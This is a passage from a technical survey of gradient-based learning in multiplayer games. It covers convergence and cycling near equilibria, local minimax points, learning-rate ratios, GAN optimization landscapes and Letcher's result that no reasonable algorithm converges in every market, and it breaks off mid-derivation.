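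Averaging recovers the equilibrium of $xy$, but it fails here because the players' average gains over time differed from the equilibrium gains. The players also ended in a cycle in a three-player version of game 2.

In the one-variable game above, learners that leave the equal equilibrium find another. But in these two games, the learners kept changing their gains indefinitely, even though they started within 0.25 of a global equilibrium and their losses were among the simplest in control theory.

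### Conditions that restore convergence

In two-player zero-sum games, a strict equilibrium cannot be a saddle, so policy gradient converges from nearby starts. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gives three nested methods that converge globally. In these methods, one player's gradient depends on the other's best reply, so the players no longer learn simultaneously and independently.

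Another approach, **natural policy gradient**, multiplies player $i$'s gradient by the inverse of $\Sigma_K$, which leaves only the bracket in the formula above. The size and direction of a step no longer depend on which states the system visits most. Hambly, Xu and Yang proved in 2023 that this method converges globally to the equilibrium in games with any number of players, if the game lasts for a fixed number of steps and random noise disturbs the state. Chao and Etesami point out that the proof needs enough noise.

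*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) states that, without noise, natural policy gradient may fail unless the players choose their starting gains and step sizes carefully. The one-variable game shows one way this can happen. Its $\Sigma_K$ is a single positive number, the same for both players, so dividing by it only rescales the steps, and the equal equilibrium remains a saddle.

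Even an approximate potential also helps. In an $\alpha$-potential game, when one player changes strategy, the change in that player's loss matches the change in a common function up to an error of $\alpha$. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) uses this structure to analyse players that run policy gradient simultaneously and independently in continuous-time games.

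The theory for exact potentials extends well beyond linear systems. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) reviews results for Markov potential games, in which players act repeatedly in an environment with changing states and their long-run losses have a common potential. With exact gradients, independent policy gradient takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium. Natural policy gradient takes about $1/\epsilon$ under an additional condition on the gap between the best action and the rest.

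Chao and Etesami looked for a condition that does not depend on linear dynamics or a potential. Their **$n$-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition** applies gradient domination to each player separately. For every player $i$ and every profile $w$,

$$\|\nabla_i\ell_i(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\Big(\ell_i(w)-\min_v\ell_i(v,w_{-i})\Big).$$

The sum of the bracket over all players is the exploitability $\mathcal E(w)$, so the condition implies $\mathcal E\le\|\xi\|^2/(2\mu)$. Every critical point is therefore a global Nash equilibrium. Linear-quadratic games satisfy the condition if the gains stay bounded and the initial states vary in every direction.

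But the condition doesn't prevent learners from avoiding an equilibrium, because it concerns one player at a time. The shared loss at the start of this section satisfies it with $\mu=1$: for player 1, both sides equal $(x+2y)^2$. To guarantee convergence, Chao and Etesami add a second inequality, which amounts to

$$\nabla\mathcal E(w)\cdot\xi(w)\ge(1-\kappa)\,\|\xi(w)\|^2 \quad\text{for some } \kappa<1.$$

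It means that if one randomly chosen player at a time takes a small enough step using its own gradient, expected exploitability shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Exploitability is then a common quantity that learning reduces, which games usually lack.

The second inequality rules out the saddle equilibria in this section. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive at nearby non-equilibrium profiles, so learners can't move away from an isolated equilibrium while exploitability keeps falling. In the opening example, exploitability at $(t,-t)$ is $t^2$, which grows as the learners move away from the equilibrium.

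For games that violate the inequality, Chao and Etesami propose a modified method. At each step, it estimates every player's best reply with an inner loop of gradient descent. If the ordinary gradient would not reduce exploitability fast enough, the method combines it with the gradient of exploitability. This requires derivatives of the other players' losses, so the players no longer learn independently.

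One of their tests used the shared loss $x^2-4xy+y^2$, which is twice the loss in the opening example with the sign of $y$ reversed. From 100 random starts, the modified method always converged to the equilibrium at the origin, while ordinary descent diverged. Whether this counts as a success depends on which side of the earlier dispute one takes, because the method finds the Nash equilibrium, but the players could lower their shared loss without limit by moving together along $(1,1)$.

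The $n$-sided condition alone excludes many games. It fails whenever a player can be stuck at a poor local minimum of its own loss, as player 1 is at both local equilibria of the two-well game. Neural network losses can also have such minima. The convergence theorems also assume that an equilibrium exists and that the gradients are Lipschitz. Linear-quadratic losses grow without bound near the edge of the stabilising region, so their gradients are Lipschitz only away from that edge.

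## Stable points that are not equilibria: quadratic games and generative adversarial networks

Gradient learners can avoid an equilibrium, and they can also converge to a point that one of them would gain by leaving. This happens even in zero-sum games with one variable per player. Let player 1 choose $x$ to minimise, and player 2 choose $y$ to maximise,

$$f(x,y) = x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2 = (x+y)^2-\tfrac12y^2.$$

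The losses are $\ell_1=f$ and $\ell_2=-f$, so

$$\xi = \begin{pmatrix}2x+2y\\-2x-y\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of $J$ is 2, so the origin is the only critical point. The eigenvalues are $0.5\pm1.32i$, and their positive real part makes the origin attracting. Because $\xi$ is linear, learners converge to the origin from any starting point if they share a step size $\gamma$ below 0.5. With $\gamma=0.1$, their distance from it roughly halves every 17 steps.

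But when $x=0$, player 2's loss is $-\tfrac12y^2$, which is highest at $y=0$. Any move away from $y=0$ lowers that loss, so the origin is not a local equilibrium. Since the game has no other critical point, it has no local equilibria.

Player 1's response keeps player 2 near $y=0$. If player 2 moves to $y=1$, its loss falls to $-0.5$. Player 1 then lowers $x$ towards its best reply, $x=-1$. There, player 2's loss is $+0.5$ and its gradient pushes $y$ back towards zero.

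Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of such games, $\tfrac a2x^2+bxy+\tfrac c2y^2$ with $a>c>0$ and $b^2>ac$. The game above has $a=b=2$ and $c=1$. Because the inequalities are strict, a small change to the coefficients doesn't remove the problem, whereas it can remove the circles in the game $xy$.

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, describe the problem as one of alignment. A strict local equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a saddle of $f$ that curves upward in player 1's directions and downward in player 2's. Here $f$ has a saddle at the origin, but it curves upward along both axes. It curves downward only in directions where one of $x$ and $y$ increases while the other decreases, and neither player can move in such a direction alone.

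### Learning rates

Suppose player 2's steps are $\tau$ times as large as player 1's. This multiplies the second row of $J$ by $\tau$, so the trace becomes $2-\tau$ and the determinant $2\tau$. If $\tau$ is below 2, the origin still attracts. If $\tau$ is above 2, both eigenvalues have negative real part and the origin repels in every direction. The learners then spiral outwards forever, because the game has no other critical point.

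The players' incentives have not changed. Chasnov and colleagues proved more generally that when each player has one variable and one player's own curvature is negative at an attracting point, some ratio of learning rates makes the point stop attracting. The other player's own curvature must be positive there, so a suitable ratio makes the trace negative.

The reverse happens if we swap the objectives, so that player 1 maximises $f$ and player 2 minimises it. The trace becomes $\tau-2$ and the determinant stays at $2\tau$, so the origin repels at equal learning rates and attracts once player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1.

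### Why strict equilibria of zero-sum games attract

The half of the correspondence that does hold in zero-sum games has a short proof. Let $w^*$ be a strict local equilibrium by the derivative test. The interaction blocks of $J$ are $\nabla^2_{xy}f$ and $-\nabla^2_{yx}f$, which cancel in the symmetric part:

$$S=\tfrac12(J+J^{\mathsf T})=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2_{xx}f&0\\0&-\nabla^2_{yy}f\end{pmatrix}.$$

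Both blocks have only positive eigenvalues, because they are the players' own curvatures. Now let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of $J$, with a possibly complex eigenvector $v$ of length 1, and write $v^*$ for its conjugate transpose. Then $\lambda=v^*Jv$. The antisymmetric part of $J$ contributes only an imaginary number to this product, so

$$\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)=v^*Sv>0.$$

The real part is in fact at least as large as the smallest own curvature.

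Unequal learning rates don't spoil this. Let $T$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 for player 1's variables and $\tau$ for player 2's, so that the learners follow $TJ$. If $TJv=\lambda v$, then $Jv=\lambda T^{-1}v$, and multiplying by $v^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)=\frac{v^*Sv}{v^*T^{-1}v}>0.$$

So a strict local equilibrium of a zero-sum game with any number of variables attracts gradient learning at every ratio of learning rates. Mazumdar and Ratliff showed that every local equilibrium is strict in almost all zero-sum games, so the exceptions are games like $xy$.

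The converse fails. If every eigenvalue of $J$ has positive real part, the trace of $S$ must be positive, but $S$ may still have negative eigenvalues. In the opening game, $S$ has entries 2 and $-1$, and the rotation mixes the two directions quickly enough for the positive curvature to outweigh the negative.

### A solution if player 2 moves first

Mazumdar and colleagues regard these attracting points as artefacts of the learning algorithm, because a player that wasn't using gradient descent would move away from them. But the origin of the opening game is the solution to a different game, in which player 2 commits to a value of $y$ and player 1 sees it before replying. Player 1's best reply is $x=-y$, which gives $f=-\tfrac12y^2$. Player 2 wants to maximize $f$, so it should choose $y=0$.

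Economists call such a solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. The order matters here because if player 1 had to move first, player 2 could make $f$ as large as it liked by choosing a large $y$.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, gave this idea a local form. They let the minimising player lead. A profile $(x^*,y^*)$ is a **local minimax point** if there are a radius $\delta_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(\delta)\to0$ as $\delta\to0$, such that for every $\delta\le\delta_0$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

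$$f(x^*,y)\le f(x^*,y^*)\le\max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le h(\delta)}f(x,y').$$

The left inequality requires the follower to be at a local best reply. The right one requires that the leader can't gain from a small move once the follower has made a small reply. The function $h$ is needed because the follower's best reply may be a much larger move than the leader's, say ten times as large.

The matching derivative test comes from solving for the follower's reply. Put the critical point at the origin. Write $H_x$ and $H_y$ for the matrices of second derivatives of $f$ in the leader's and the follower's own variables, and $M$ for the mixed block $\nabla^2_{xy}f$. Suppose that $H_y$ has only negative eigenvalues. After a small move $x$, the follower's best reply is approximately $y=-H_y^{-1}M^{\mathsf T}x$. Substituting it back leaves the leader facing a quadratic in $x$ whose curvature matrix is

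$$C=H_x-M H_y^{-1}M^{\mathsf T}.$$

If all eigenvalues of $C$ are positive, the profile is a strict local minimax point. The test for a local equilibrium instead requires all eigenvalues of $H_x$ to be positive. The term added to $H_x$ in $C$ is never negative, so every strict local equilibrium passes the new test, but a leader at a local maximum of its own loss can pass too. In Jin and colleagues' example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, player 1's own curvature at the origin is $-2$, while $C=-2+25/2=10.5$.

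When player 2 leads, all the signs reverse and the solution is a local maximin point. The origin of the opening game is such a point, because the follower's curvature $f_{xx}$ is 2 and the leader faces a curvature of $1-4/2=-1$, which is negative, as a maximiser needs. A point is a strict local equilibrium exactly when it passes both the minimax and maximin tests, so the order of play makes no difference at such a point.

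Local minimax points exist in some games that have no local equilibrium. For $f=\sin(x+y)$, the two players' second derivatives of $f$ are equal everywhere, so no point is locally optimal for both. But if player 1 moves first, every profile with $x+y=\pi/2$ is a local minimax point, because player 2 can restore $f=1$ after any move by player 1.

Jin and colleagues show that some games on bounded sets have no local minimax point, although a global one always exists there if $f$ is continuous. For $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, the global solutions are $x=0$ with $y=\pi$ or $y=-\pi$. At $(0,\pi)$ player 1's gradient is about 0.63, so a gradient learner moves away. Player 1 should be deterred from moving because player 2 would respond by jumping to $-\pi$, but a gradient learner doesn't make such jumps.

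### Making the follower learn faster

If player 2 learns much faster than player 1, it nearly finishes replying before player 1 takes its next step, so player 1 in effect descends the loss that remains after player 2's reply. As $\tau$ grows, some eigenvalues of the rescaled Jacobian approach those of $C$, and the rest approach $\tau$ times those of $-\nabla^2_{yy}f$. Jin and colleagues concluded that, in the limit, the attracting points are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases where $\nabla^2_{yy}f$ is singular.

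Training a network requires a finite ratio, and Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that a finite ratio is enough. For every non-degenerate critical point there is a threshold $\tau^*$ such that the point attracts at all larger ratios if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. If an attracting point is not a strict local minimax point, it repels at all ratios above some finite value. To find $\tau^*$, they form a polynomial in $\tau$ that vanishes whenever two eigenvalues of the rescaled Jacobian add up to zero, which happens when an eigenvalue or a complex pair reaches the imaginary axis. The threshold is the largest positive root. For $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ it is 1, so the origin attracts whenever player 2 learns faster than player 1.

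The threshold depends on curvatures at a point that the learners haven't reached yet. A larger ratio also slows training, because player 2's curvature limits its step size and player 1's step must be $\tau$ times smaller. The theorem is local and doesn't rule out cycles. In the opening game, a ratio above 2 makes the origin unstable, but the learners have no other point to converge to.

Unequal rates also reveal attracting points that no order of play can justify. One of Fiez and Ratliff's examples, rescaled, gives player 1 the variables $x$ and $u$ and player 2 the variables $y$ and $v$:

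$$\big(x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2\big)+\big(-\tfrac12u^2+2uv-v^2\big).$$

The first bracket is the opening game, where the origin attracts when $\tau<2$. In the second, it attracts when $\tau>\tfrac12$. The origin of the combined game therefore attracts at equal rates, although player 2 would gain by changing $y$ and player 1 would gain by changing $u$. It is not a local Stackelberg equilibrium either, whichever player leads, because the follower must be at a local best reply and neither player is. It could count as an equilibrium if player 2 committed to $y$ and player 1 to $u$ before both replied with their other variable, but nobody proposes this as a model. Fiez and Ratliff also build a larger game with the same behaviour at the origin and two strict local equilibria elsewhere, so learners can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium even when equilibria exist.

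### The cubic example

Letcher and colleagues defend a point of this general kind with the losses

$$\ell_1=x^3+xy,\qquad \ell_2=-xy.$$

The origin is not a local equilibrium, because player 1 can gain by moving to a slightly negative $x$, where $x^3$ is negative. It is still a stable fixed point by their definition, because $J$ is invertible there and $J+J^{\mathsf T}=0$. They argue that player 1 "would later be punished" for leaving, since the terms $\pm xy$ dominate near the origin.

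The argument is weaker than it looks. The eigenvalues of $J$ are $\pm i$, so the origin isn't an attracting point. In continuous time the learners follow $dx/dt=-3x^2-y$ and $dy/dt=x$, which conserves

$$e^{6y}\Big(x^2+\tfrac y3-\tfrac1{18}\Big).$$

If the bracket is negative at the start, the learners circle the origin forever. Player 1's loss averages zero over a full lap, the same as at the origin, so player 1 gives back its gains but no more. If the bracket is positive at the start, as it is at $x=0.3$, $y=0$, both variables go to minus infinity, and so does player 1's loss. With steps of finite size, even learners that start close to the origin spiral outwards. In the quadratic game, by contrast, there is a net punishment, because player 2 loses more from player 1's best reply than it had gained.

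### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network, the generator turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, such as an image. The discriminator receives a real or a generated sample and outputs $D$, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. In the original game of Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises

$$\mathbb E\log D(\text{real})+\mathbb E\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big).$$

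If training goes well, the generated samples become hard to tell from real ones. With the common "non-saturating" loss, the generator instead minimises $-\log D(G(z))$, which gives it larger gradients while its samples are still poor. That game is no longer zero-sum, so the proof above doesn't guarantee that its strict equilibria attract. In a Wasserstein network, the discriminator gives a score that can be any real number but whose slope may not exceed 1, and the players compete over the difference between the average scores of real and generated samples. Adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss is a common way to enforce the slope limit approximately.

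Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, asked whether such networks really rotate during training and whether they end at local equilibria. They first gave a small example of how a generator could rest at a saddle of its own loss. The generator has two parameters and the discriminator has one, $\varphi$, which controls the direction in which the generator's loss decreases. When the generator starts to move in that direction, the discriminator changes $\varphi$, which rotates the saddle so that the loss increases in that direction instead. The eigenvalues of $J$ are about $0.18$ and $0.41\pm3.27i$. Their real parts are all positive, so the point attracts. Similarly, a ball stays at the centre of a saddle-shaped surface that spins fast enough, and physicists trap ions in this way.

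To measure rotation in large networks, they drew a straight line in parameter space from the random initial parameters to the best-performing ones and extended it slightly beyond. They then computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the game gradient at points along the line. If the end point only attracts, the gradient lies along the line and the cosine switches sign as the line passes the end point. If there is only rotation, the gradient is perpendicular to the line almost everywhere, and the cosine shows a bump close to the end point. A mixture of attraction and rotation produces both the sign switch and the bump. The method needs only gradients, so it takes little compute even for large networks.

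They also computed the largest-magnitude eigenvalues of $J$ and of each player's own curvature matrix. These matrices are too large to store, but standard eigenvalue routines need only their products with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute. One clearly negative eigenvalue of a player's curvature matrix is enough to show that the player isn't at a local minimum.

The tests covered the non-saturating loss and the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty, on three kinds of data:

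- 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, with one hidden layer of 100 units in each network
- 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with convolutional networks
- the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with a deeper residual network.

The experiments on numbers used extragradient with the full dataset at every step, because plain gradient descent was unstable. The reported image results come from ExtraAdam, which combines extragradient with the Adam optimiser.

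Every combination showed the bump that indicates rotation, and almost all had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. In every combination the generator ended at a saddle of its own loss. The samples were still good. Berard and colleagues evaluated them with the Inception score, which uses a trained classifier to measure how recognisable and varied images are. Samples from models trained with the two losses scored 8.97 and 9.46 on the digits, where real digits score 9.9, and 7.33 and 7.65 on CIFAR-10.

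The evidence that these points aren't local equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they attract. A single negative curvature rules out a local equilibrium, but confirming that a point attracts means checking that every eigenvalue of $J$ has positive real part, and the researchers computed only the largest ones. Some of those had negative real part at the end point reached with the Wasserstein loss on the mixture of bell curves, and Adam sometimes stopped at unstable points on CIFAR-10. Sampling noise kept the networks moving near a critical point without quite reaching it. An ordinary network with a single loss can also finish training with some negative curvature, so part of what they found may have nothing to do with games.

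The order of play could explain some of these points, but not all. A generator at a saddle and a discriminator at a minimum would fit a local minimax point with the generator as leader. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, however, both players were at saddles, so neither could be a follower making a local best reply. That makes this end point more like the four-variable example than the opening game.

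### Networks with no equilibrium to find

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested more directly whether trained networks meet the definition of equilibrium. They trained three standard kinds of adversarial network on the MNIST digits and on the CelebA face photographs, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a local equilibrium, small changes to the generator couldn't have improved its loss, but in all six runs the loss fell rapidly from the beginning, and the pictures lost all their quality.

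This test can't distinguish a generator at a saddle from one whose gradient had not reached zero, but either way the trained pair wasn't a local equilibrium. The test also shows that a generator's loss against one fixed discriminator is a poor measure of the quality of its pictures.

They also proved that some of these games have no equilibrium at all. In the simplest case, the data are numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma>1$. The generator outputs $wz+u$, where $z$ has standard deviation 1 and $|w|$ may not exceed 1, so its samples can't be as spread out as the data. Such limits are realistic, since designers often regularise generators in ways that keep them from reproducing the training data exactly.

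In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, player 1's strategy must minimise its worst-case loss. With the Wasserstein loss, this means the generator must have $u=0$ and $|w|=1$. The discriminator's only best reply to this generator, up to a constant, is the score $|x|$, because real samples lie further from zero. The generator can then reduce its loss by shifting its mean $u$ in either direction, which increases the average distance of its samples from zero. So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium, even though the generator with $u=0$ and $|w|=1$ is the best available. If instead $\sigma<1$ and $|w|$ must be at least 1, the best score is $-|x|$, the generator's best mean is still $u=0$, and an equilibrium exists.

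If the generator can match the data exactly, an equilibrium exists in which the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Fiez and Ratliff assume a relaxed form of this condition to prove that adversarial networks with a gradient penalty converge at every learning-rate ratio when training starts near an equilibrium. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, however, the ratio affected image quality, and the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

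Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a compromise, the **proximal equilibrium**, which is a Nash equilibrium after one replaces $f$ by

$$f_\lambda(x,y)=\max_{v}\Big\{f(x,v)-\lambda\|v-y\|^2\Big\}.$$

A proximal equilibrium allows the discriminator to adjust a little in reply when the generator deviates. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that letting $\lambda$ go to infinity gives the Nash equilibrium, and letting it go to zero gives the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, player 1's curvature at the origin becomes $12.5/(1+\lambda)-2$, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium for $\lambda$ below 5.25 but not for larger values. For Wasserstein networks, it has been proved that the best generator is part of a proximal equilibrium.

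These measurements all date from around 2020. Most image generators now use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images by minimising a single loss, so the results are more informative about learning in games than about current image generators.

### Methods that reach only local equilibria

Some researchers kept the equilibrium as the target and changed the learning rule. Methods that correct for rotation do not help here. In the opening game, the symplectic adjustment with $\lambda=1$ raises the trace at the origin from 1 to 9 and the determinant from 2 to 10, so the learners converge to the wrong point faster.

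**Local symplectic surgery**, the method of Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, approximates the flow

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\tfrac12\Big(\xi+J^{\mathsf T}\big(J^{\mathsf T}J+\lambda I\big)^{-1}J^{\mathsf T}\xi\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small non-negative number that depends on $w$ and is zero only at critical points. Near a critical point $w^*$ where $J$ is invertible, $\xi\approx J(w-w^*)$, and the second term in the bracket reduces to $J^{\mathsf T}(w-w^*)$. The learners therefore follow $\tfrac12(J+J^{\mathsf T})=S$ instead of $J$. In a zero-sum game $S$ contains only the players' own curvatures, so a critical point attracts exactly when it passes the equilibrium test. The eigenvalues of $S$ are real, so the learners don't rotate on their way in either.

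The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which no critical point has an eigenvalue with zero real part, and it assumes that the correction never cancels $\xi$ away from critical points. The game $xy$ violates both conditions. With $\lambda=0$, its correction is exactly $-\xi$, so neither player would move.

Computing the inverse directly would be infeasible for a network with millions of parameters, so the method runs a second, faster process alongside training that tracks the solution of the linear system, using only products of $J$ and $J^{\mathsf T}$ with vectors. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of the other second-order corrections, a small multiple of an ordinary gradient step. The players must share derivatives, so they can't learn independently. In a test game with three local equilibria and one attracting point that wasn't an equilibrium, gradient descent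 and other recent methods could end at any of the four points, while the new method could end only at the three equilibria. On a small adversarial network, it took about as many steps as simultaneous gradient descent to reach a suitable solution.

Adolphs and colleagues had proposed a different correction in 2018, called curvature exploitation. Each player looks for the direction in which its own loss curves downward most and adds a step along it. At the origin of the opening game, this would push player 2 away even though its gradient is zero. Finding that direction requires repeatedly multiplying the player's curvature matrix by vectors. According to Jin and colleagues, the stable points of both methods are exactly the Nash equilibria.

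*A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) develops a low-rank version of the symplectic adjustment that requires less computation, and analyzes its convergence for equilibria in the interior of the strategy sets. The analysis doesn't apply to equilibria on the boundary, because the gradients need not be zero there.

A rule that accepts only local equilibria is of little use in a game that has none. In the opening game, local symplectic surgery with $\lambda=0$ gives $dx/dt=-2x$ and $dy/dt=y$, so player 1's strategy converges to zero while player 2's diverges to infinity. This behaviour is correct according to the theorem, but it produces no solution.

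Jin and colleagues object to using Nash equilibrium as the target. In adversarial training, a designer picks a classifier and an attacker then looks for inputs that fool it, so the classifier should perform well against an attacker that responds to it. They see generative adversarial networks the same way. The frozen-discriminator test supports them, since the generator's gain from deviating was useless for producing pictures. Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator needs an equilibrium, and whether equilibria with good generators exist.

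This defence works when one designer owns both players and cares about only one of them. If the players are separate parties, missed gains matter to the player who misses them. Suppose that player 1 in the opening game takes gradient steps of size 0.1 from the origin, while player 2 can jump to any point. Player 2 moves to $y=10$ and has a loss of $-50$. After player 1's first step, player 2's loss is still $-14$. As player 1 takes its second step, player 2 jumps back to $y=0$, where player 2's loss is about $-13$. All three losses are lower than player 2's loss of zero at the origin.

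## A game with no acceptable resting point

In the quadratic game of the previous section, a rule that stops only at local equilibria sent player 2's strategy to infinity, but this benefited player 2, whose loss fell without limit along the way. Letcher built a game in which both players' losses instead go to infinity far from the origin, and both players would want to leave the only critical point.

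### Two losses and one critical point

Player 1 chooses $x$, player 2 chooses $y$, and the losses are

$$\ell_1=\tfrac16x^6-\tfrac12x^2+xy+g,\qquad \ell_2=\tfrac16y^6-\tfrac12y^2-xy-g,$$

$$g=\frac14\left(\frac{y^4}{1+x^2}-\frac{x^4}{1+y^2}\right).$$

Each player's loss has a private part, which depends only on that player's own number, and an interaction part, which is $xy+g$ for player 1 and its negative for player 2, so the interaction parts sum to zero. Letcher calls games of this kind markets. They include all two-player zero-sum games, and therefore the original generative adversarial networks. The restriction to markets matters because any smooth vector field is the game gradient of some game, so a failure in an arbitrary game would be unsurprising.

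Both losses are coercive, meaning they grow without bound in every direction. In player 1's loss, $x^6/6$ produces this growth when $x$ is large, and $y^4/(4(1+x^2))$ produces it when $y$ is large and $x$ stays bounded. The terms $-\tfrac12x^2$ and $-\tfrac12y^2$ create a hump at the origin. The terms $\pm xy$ give the players opposite incentives around it, which prevents their gradients from both being zero anywhere else.

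To prove that the origin is the only critical point, Letcher uses a symmetry: a quarter turn of the plane swaps the players' roles, so it is enough to check $x,y\ge0$. There, player 2's gradient can be zero at a positive $y$ only if $y$ lies between 1 and 1.5, and player 1's gradient is positive throughout that strip. At the origin,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each player's loss has curvature $-1$ in that player's own action, so both players are at a local maximum of their own loss. The Jacobian of the players' gradients has eigenvalues $-1\pm i$, so gradient learners spiral away from this point.

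Letcher calls a critical point a **strict maximum** if $J+J^{\mathsf T}$ has only negative eigenvalues. The critical point here qualifies, since $J+J^{\mathsf T}=-2I$. Being a strict maximum is a stronger condition than each player being at its own maximum. If $J$ had rows $(-1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$, each player's own curvature would be negative, but $J+J^{\mathsf T}$ would have a positive eigenvalue. Avoiding strict maxima is therefore a weak requirement for an algorithm.

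### Four outcomes

Letcher calls an algorithm **reasonable** if it meets two requirements. First, it stays put only at critical points. Second, for any strict maximum and any bounded region of starting points, the algorithm's settings can be chosen, for example by making the step size small enough, so that the points in the region that lead to the maximum have zero volume. The definition doesn't require players to act in their own interest, so the symplectic adjustment qualifies.

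In this game an algorithm can do only four things:

1. The strategies grow without bound, and both losses become arbitrarily large.
2. The strategies converge to the origin, where either player could gain by any small move.
3. The strategies converge to a point that is not critical, where at least one player could gain by following its gradient.
4. The strategies stay in a bounded region and never converge. Letcher calls this cycling, although the path may be irregular.

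A reasonable algorithm avoids the second and third outcomes, so it must diverge or cycle. With a single coercive and analytic loss, gradient descent with small steps is reasonable and always converges. Letcher's theorem shows that no algorithm can be reasonable and always converge in all two-player markets. The theorem covers every rule that computes the next profile from the previous ones, so longer memory, second derivatives and access to the other player's loss do not help.

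The fourth outcome is the least bad. Letcher objects that anyone who stops the run gets a non-critical point, and that agents which keep learning behave inconsistently, but in this game each player has a lower average loss when cycling than at the origin. In continuous time, every start except the origin leads to a closed orbit whose distance from the origin stays between about 1.27 and 1.62. Neither $|x|$ nor $|y|$ exceeds $3^{1/4}\approx1.316$ on this orbit, so the total loss, $\tfrac16(x^6+y^6)-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, is below zero except at isolated points. By the quarter-turn symmetry, the two players have equal average losses over a cycle, so each averages less than zero, its loss at the origin.

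The same construction can't work with a single loss, because a continuous loss that grows without bound in every direction has a global minimum where a learner can rest. Letcher's two losses also have global minima, but at different points. Player 1's loss is lowest, at about $-1.75$, near $(1.31,-1.43)$ and at its mirror image. At the first point, player 2 has a loss of about 2.15 and a gradient of about $-4.6$, so it raises $y$, which player 1 can't control.

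It also follows that no quantity can measure these players' progress the way the loss measures a single learner's. Suppose a continuous quantity, bounded below, fell at every step of a reasonable algorithm except where the algorithm stays put. Along a bounded run the quantity would level off, so the run could accumulate only at points where the algorithm stays put. These are critical points, and the origin is the only one, so the run would converge to the origin. But the origin is a strict maximum, which a reasonable algorithm avoids.

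### An equilibrium that learners almost never find

One might blame the failure on the lack of any equilibrium. Letcher's second theorem puts one back. He changes the game inside a small disc of radius $\sigma$ around the origin, so that $J$ there becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The origin is now a strict local equilibrium that attracts gradient learners, and it is still the only critical point. Outside the disc, the game gradient is the same as before. (The losses have a kink on the edge of the disc.)

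A run that never enters the disc proceeds exactly as it would in the unchanged game, where a reasonable algorithm almost never converges to the origin. Letcher therefore picks $\sigma$ so small that the learners are unlikely to start in the disc or wander into it. For any reasonable algorithm and any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points, some $\sigma$ makes the probability of missing the equilibrium arbitrarily close to 1.

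One step of the proof treats a run that comes arbitrarily close to the origin as one that converges there. The definition doesn't justify this, because an algorithm could keep returning ever closer without settling. This gap doesn't matter for gradient descent with small steps, which can reach a point very near the repelling origin only from a point even nearer.

Suppose $\sigma=0.01$ and both players draw their starting numbers from a standard normal distribution. They start inside the disc about once in 20,000 tries, and gradient learners that start outside it and take small steps never enter it. The equilibrium they miss is only local, because with the other player at zero, either player could lower its loss by about 0.76 by jumping to $1.27$ or $-1.27$.

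### One zero-sum game that defeats the known repairs

The first theorem doesn't specify which failure a given algorithm will show. Letcher ran a set of existing methods in the first game 1,000 times, and every run ended in a cycle. The runs used normally distributed starting points, a step size of 0.01 and, for consensus optimisation, a weight of 0.01.

For a proof he turned to a simpler game, which is fully zero-sum:

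$$\ell_1=xy-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac14y^4=-\ell_2.$$

The origin is again the only critical point, with the same $J$. Each player's loss goes to infinity if that player alone moves far away, though the two losses cannot both do so at the same time because the game is zero-sum. Letcher proved that many methods, with small enough settings, almost surely stay bounded and never converge in this game. These include simultaneous and alternating gradient descent, extragradient, optimistic gradient, consensus optimisation, the symplectic adjustment, competitive gradient descent (which solves a simplified version of the game at each step) and opponent-shaping methods, in which a player anticipates how its own step will change the other's learning. The experiments on this game consist of one plotted run per method.

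The proof has two halves. Far out, the gradient pushes the players back, because

$$\xi\cdot w=x^4+y^4-x^2-y^2>1\quad\text{whenever } x^2+y^2>3.$$

Near the origin, each method's correction is too weak to turn repulsion into attraction. For consensus optimisation with weight $\lambda$, the corrected matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1+2\lambda&1\\-1&-1+2\lambda\end{pmatrix},$$

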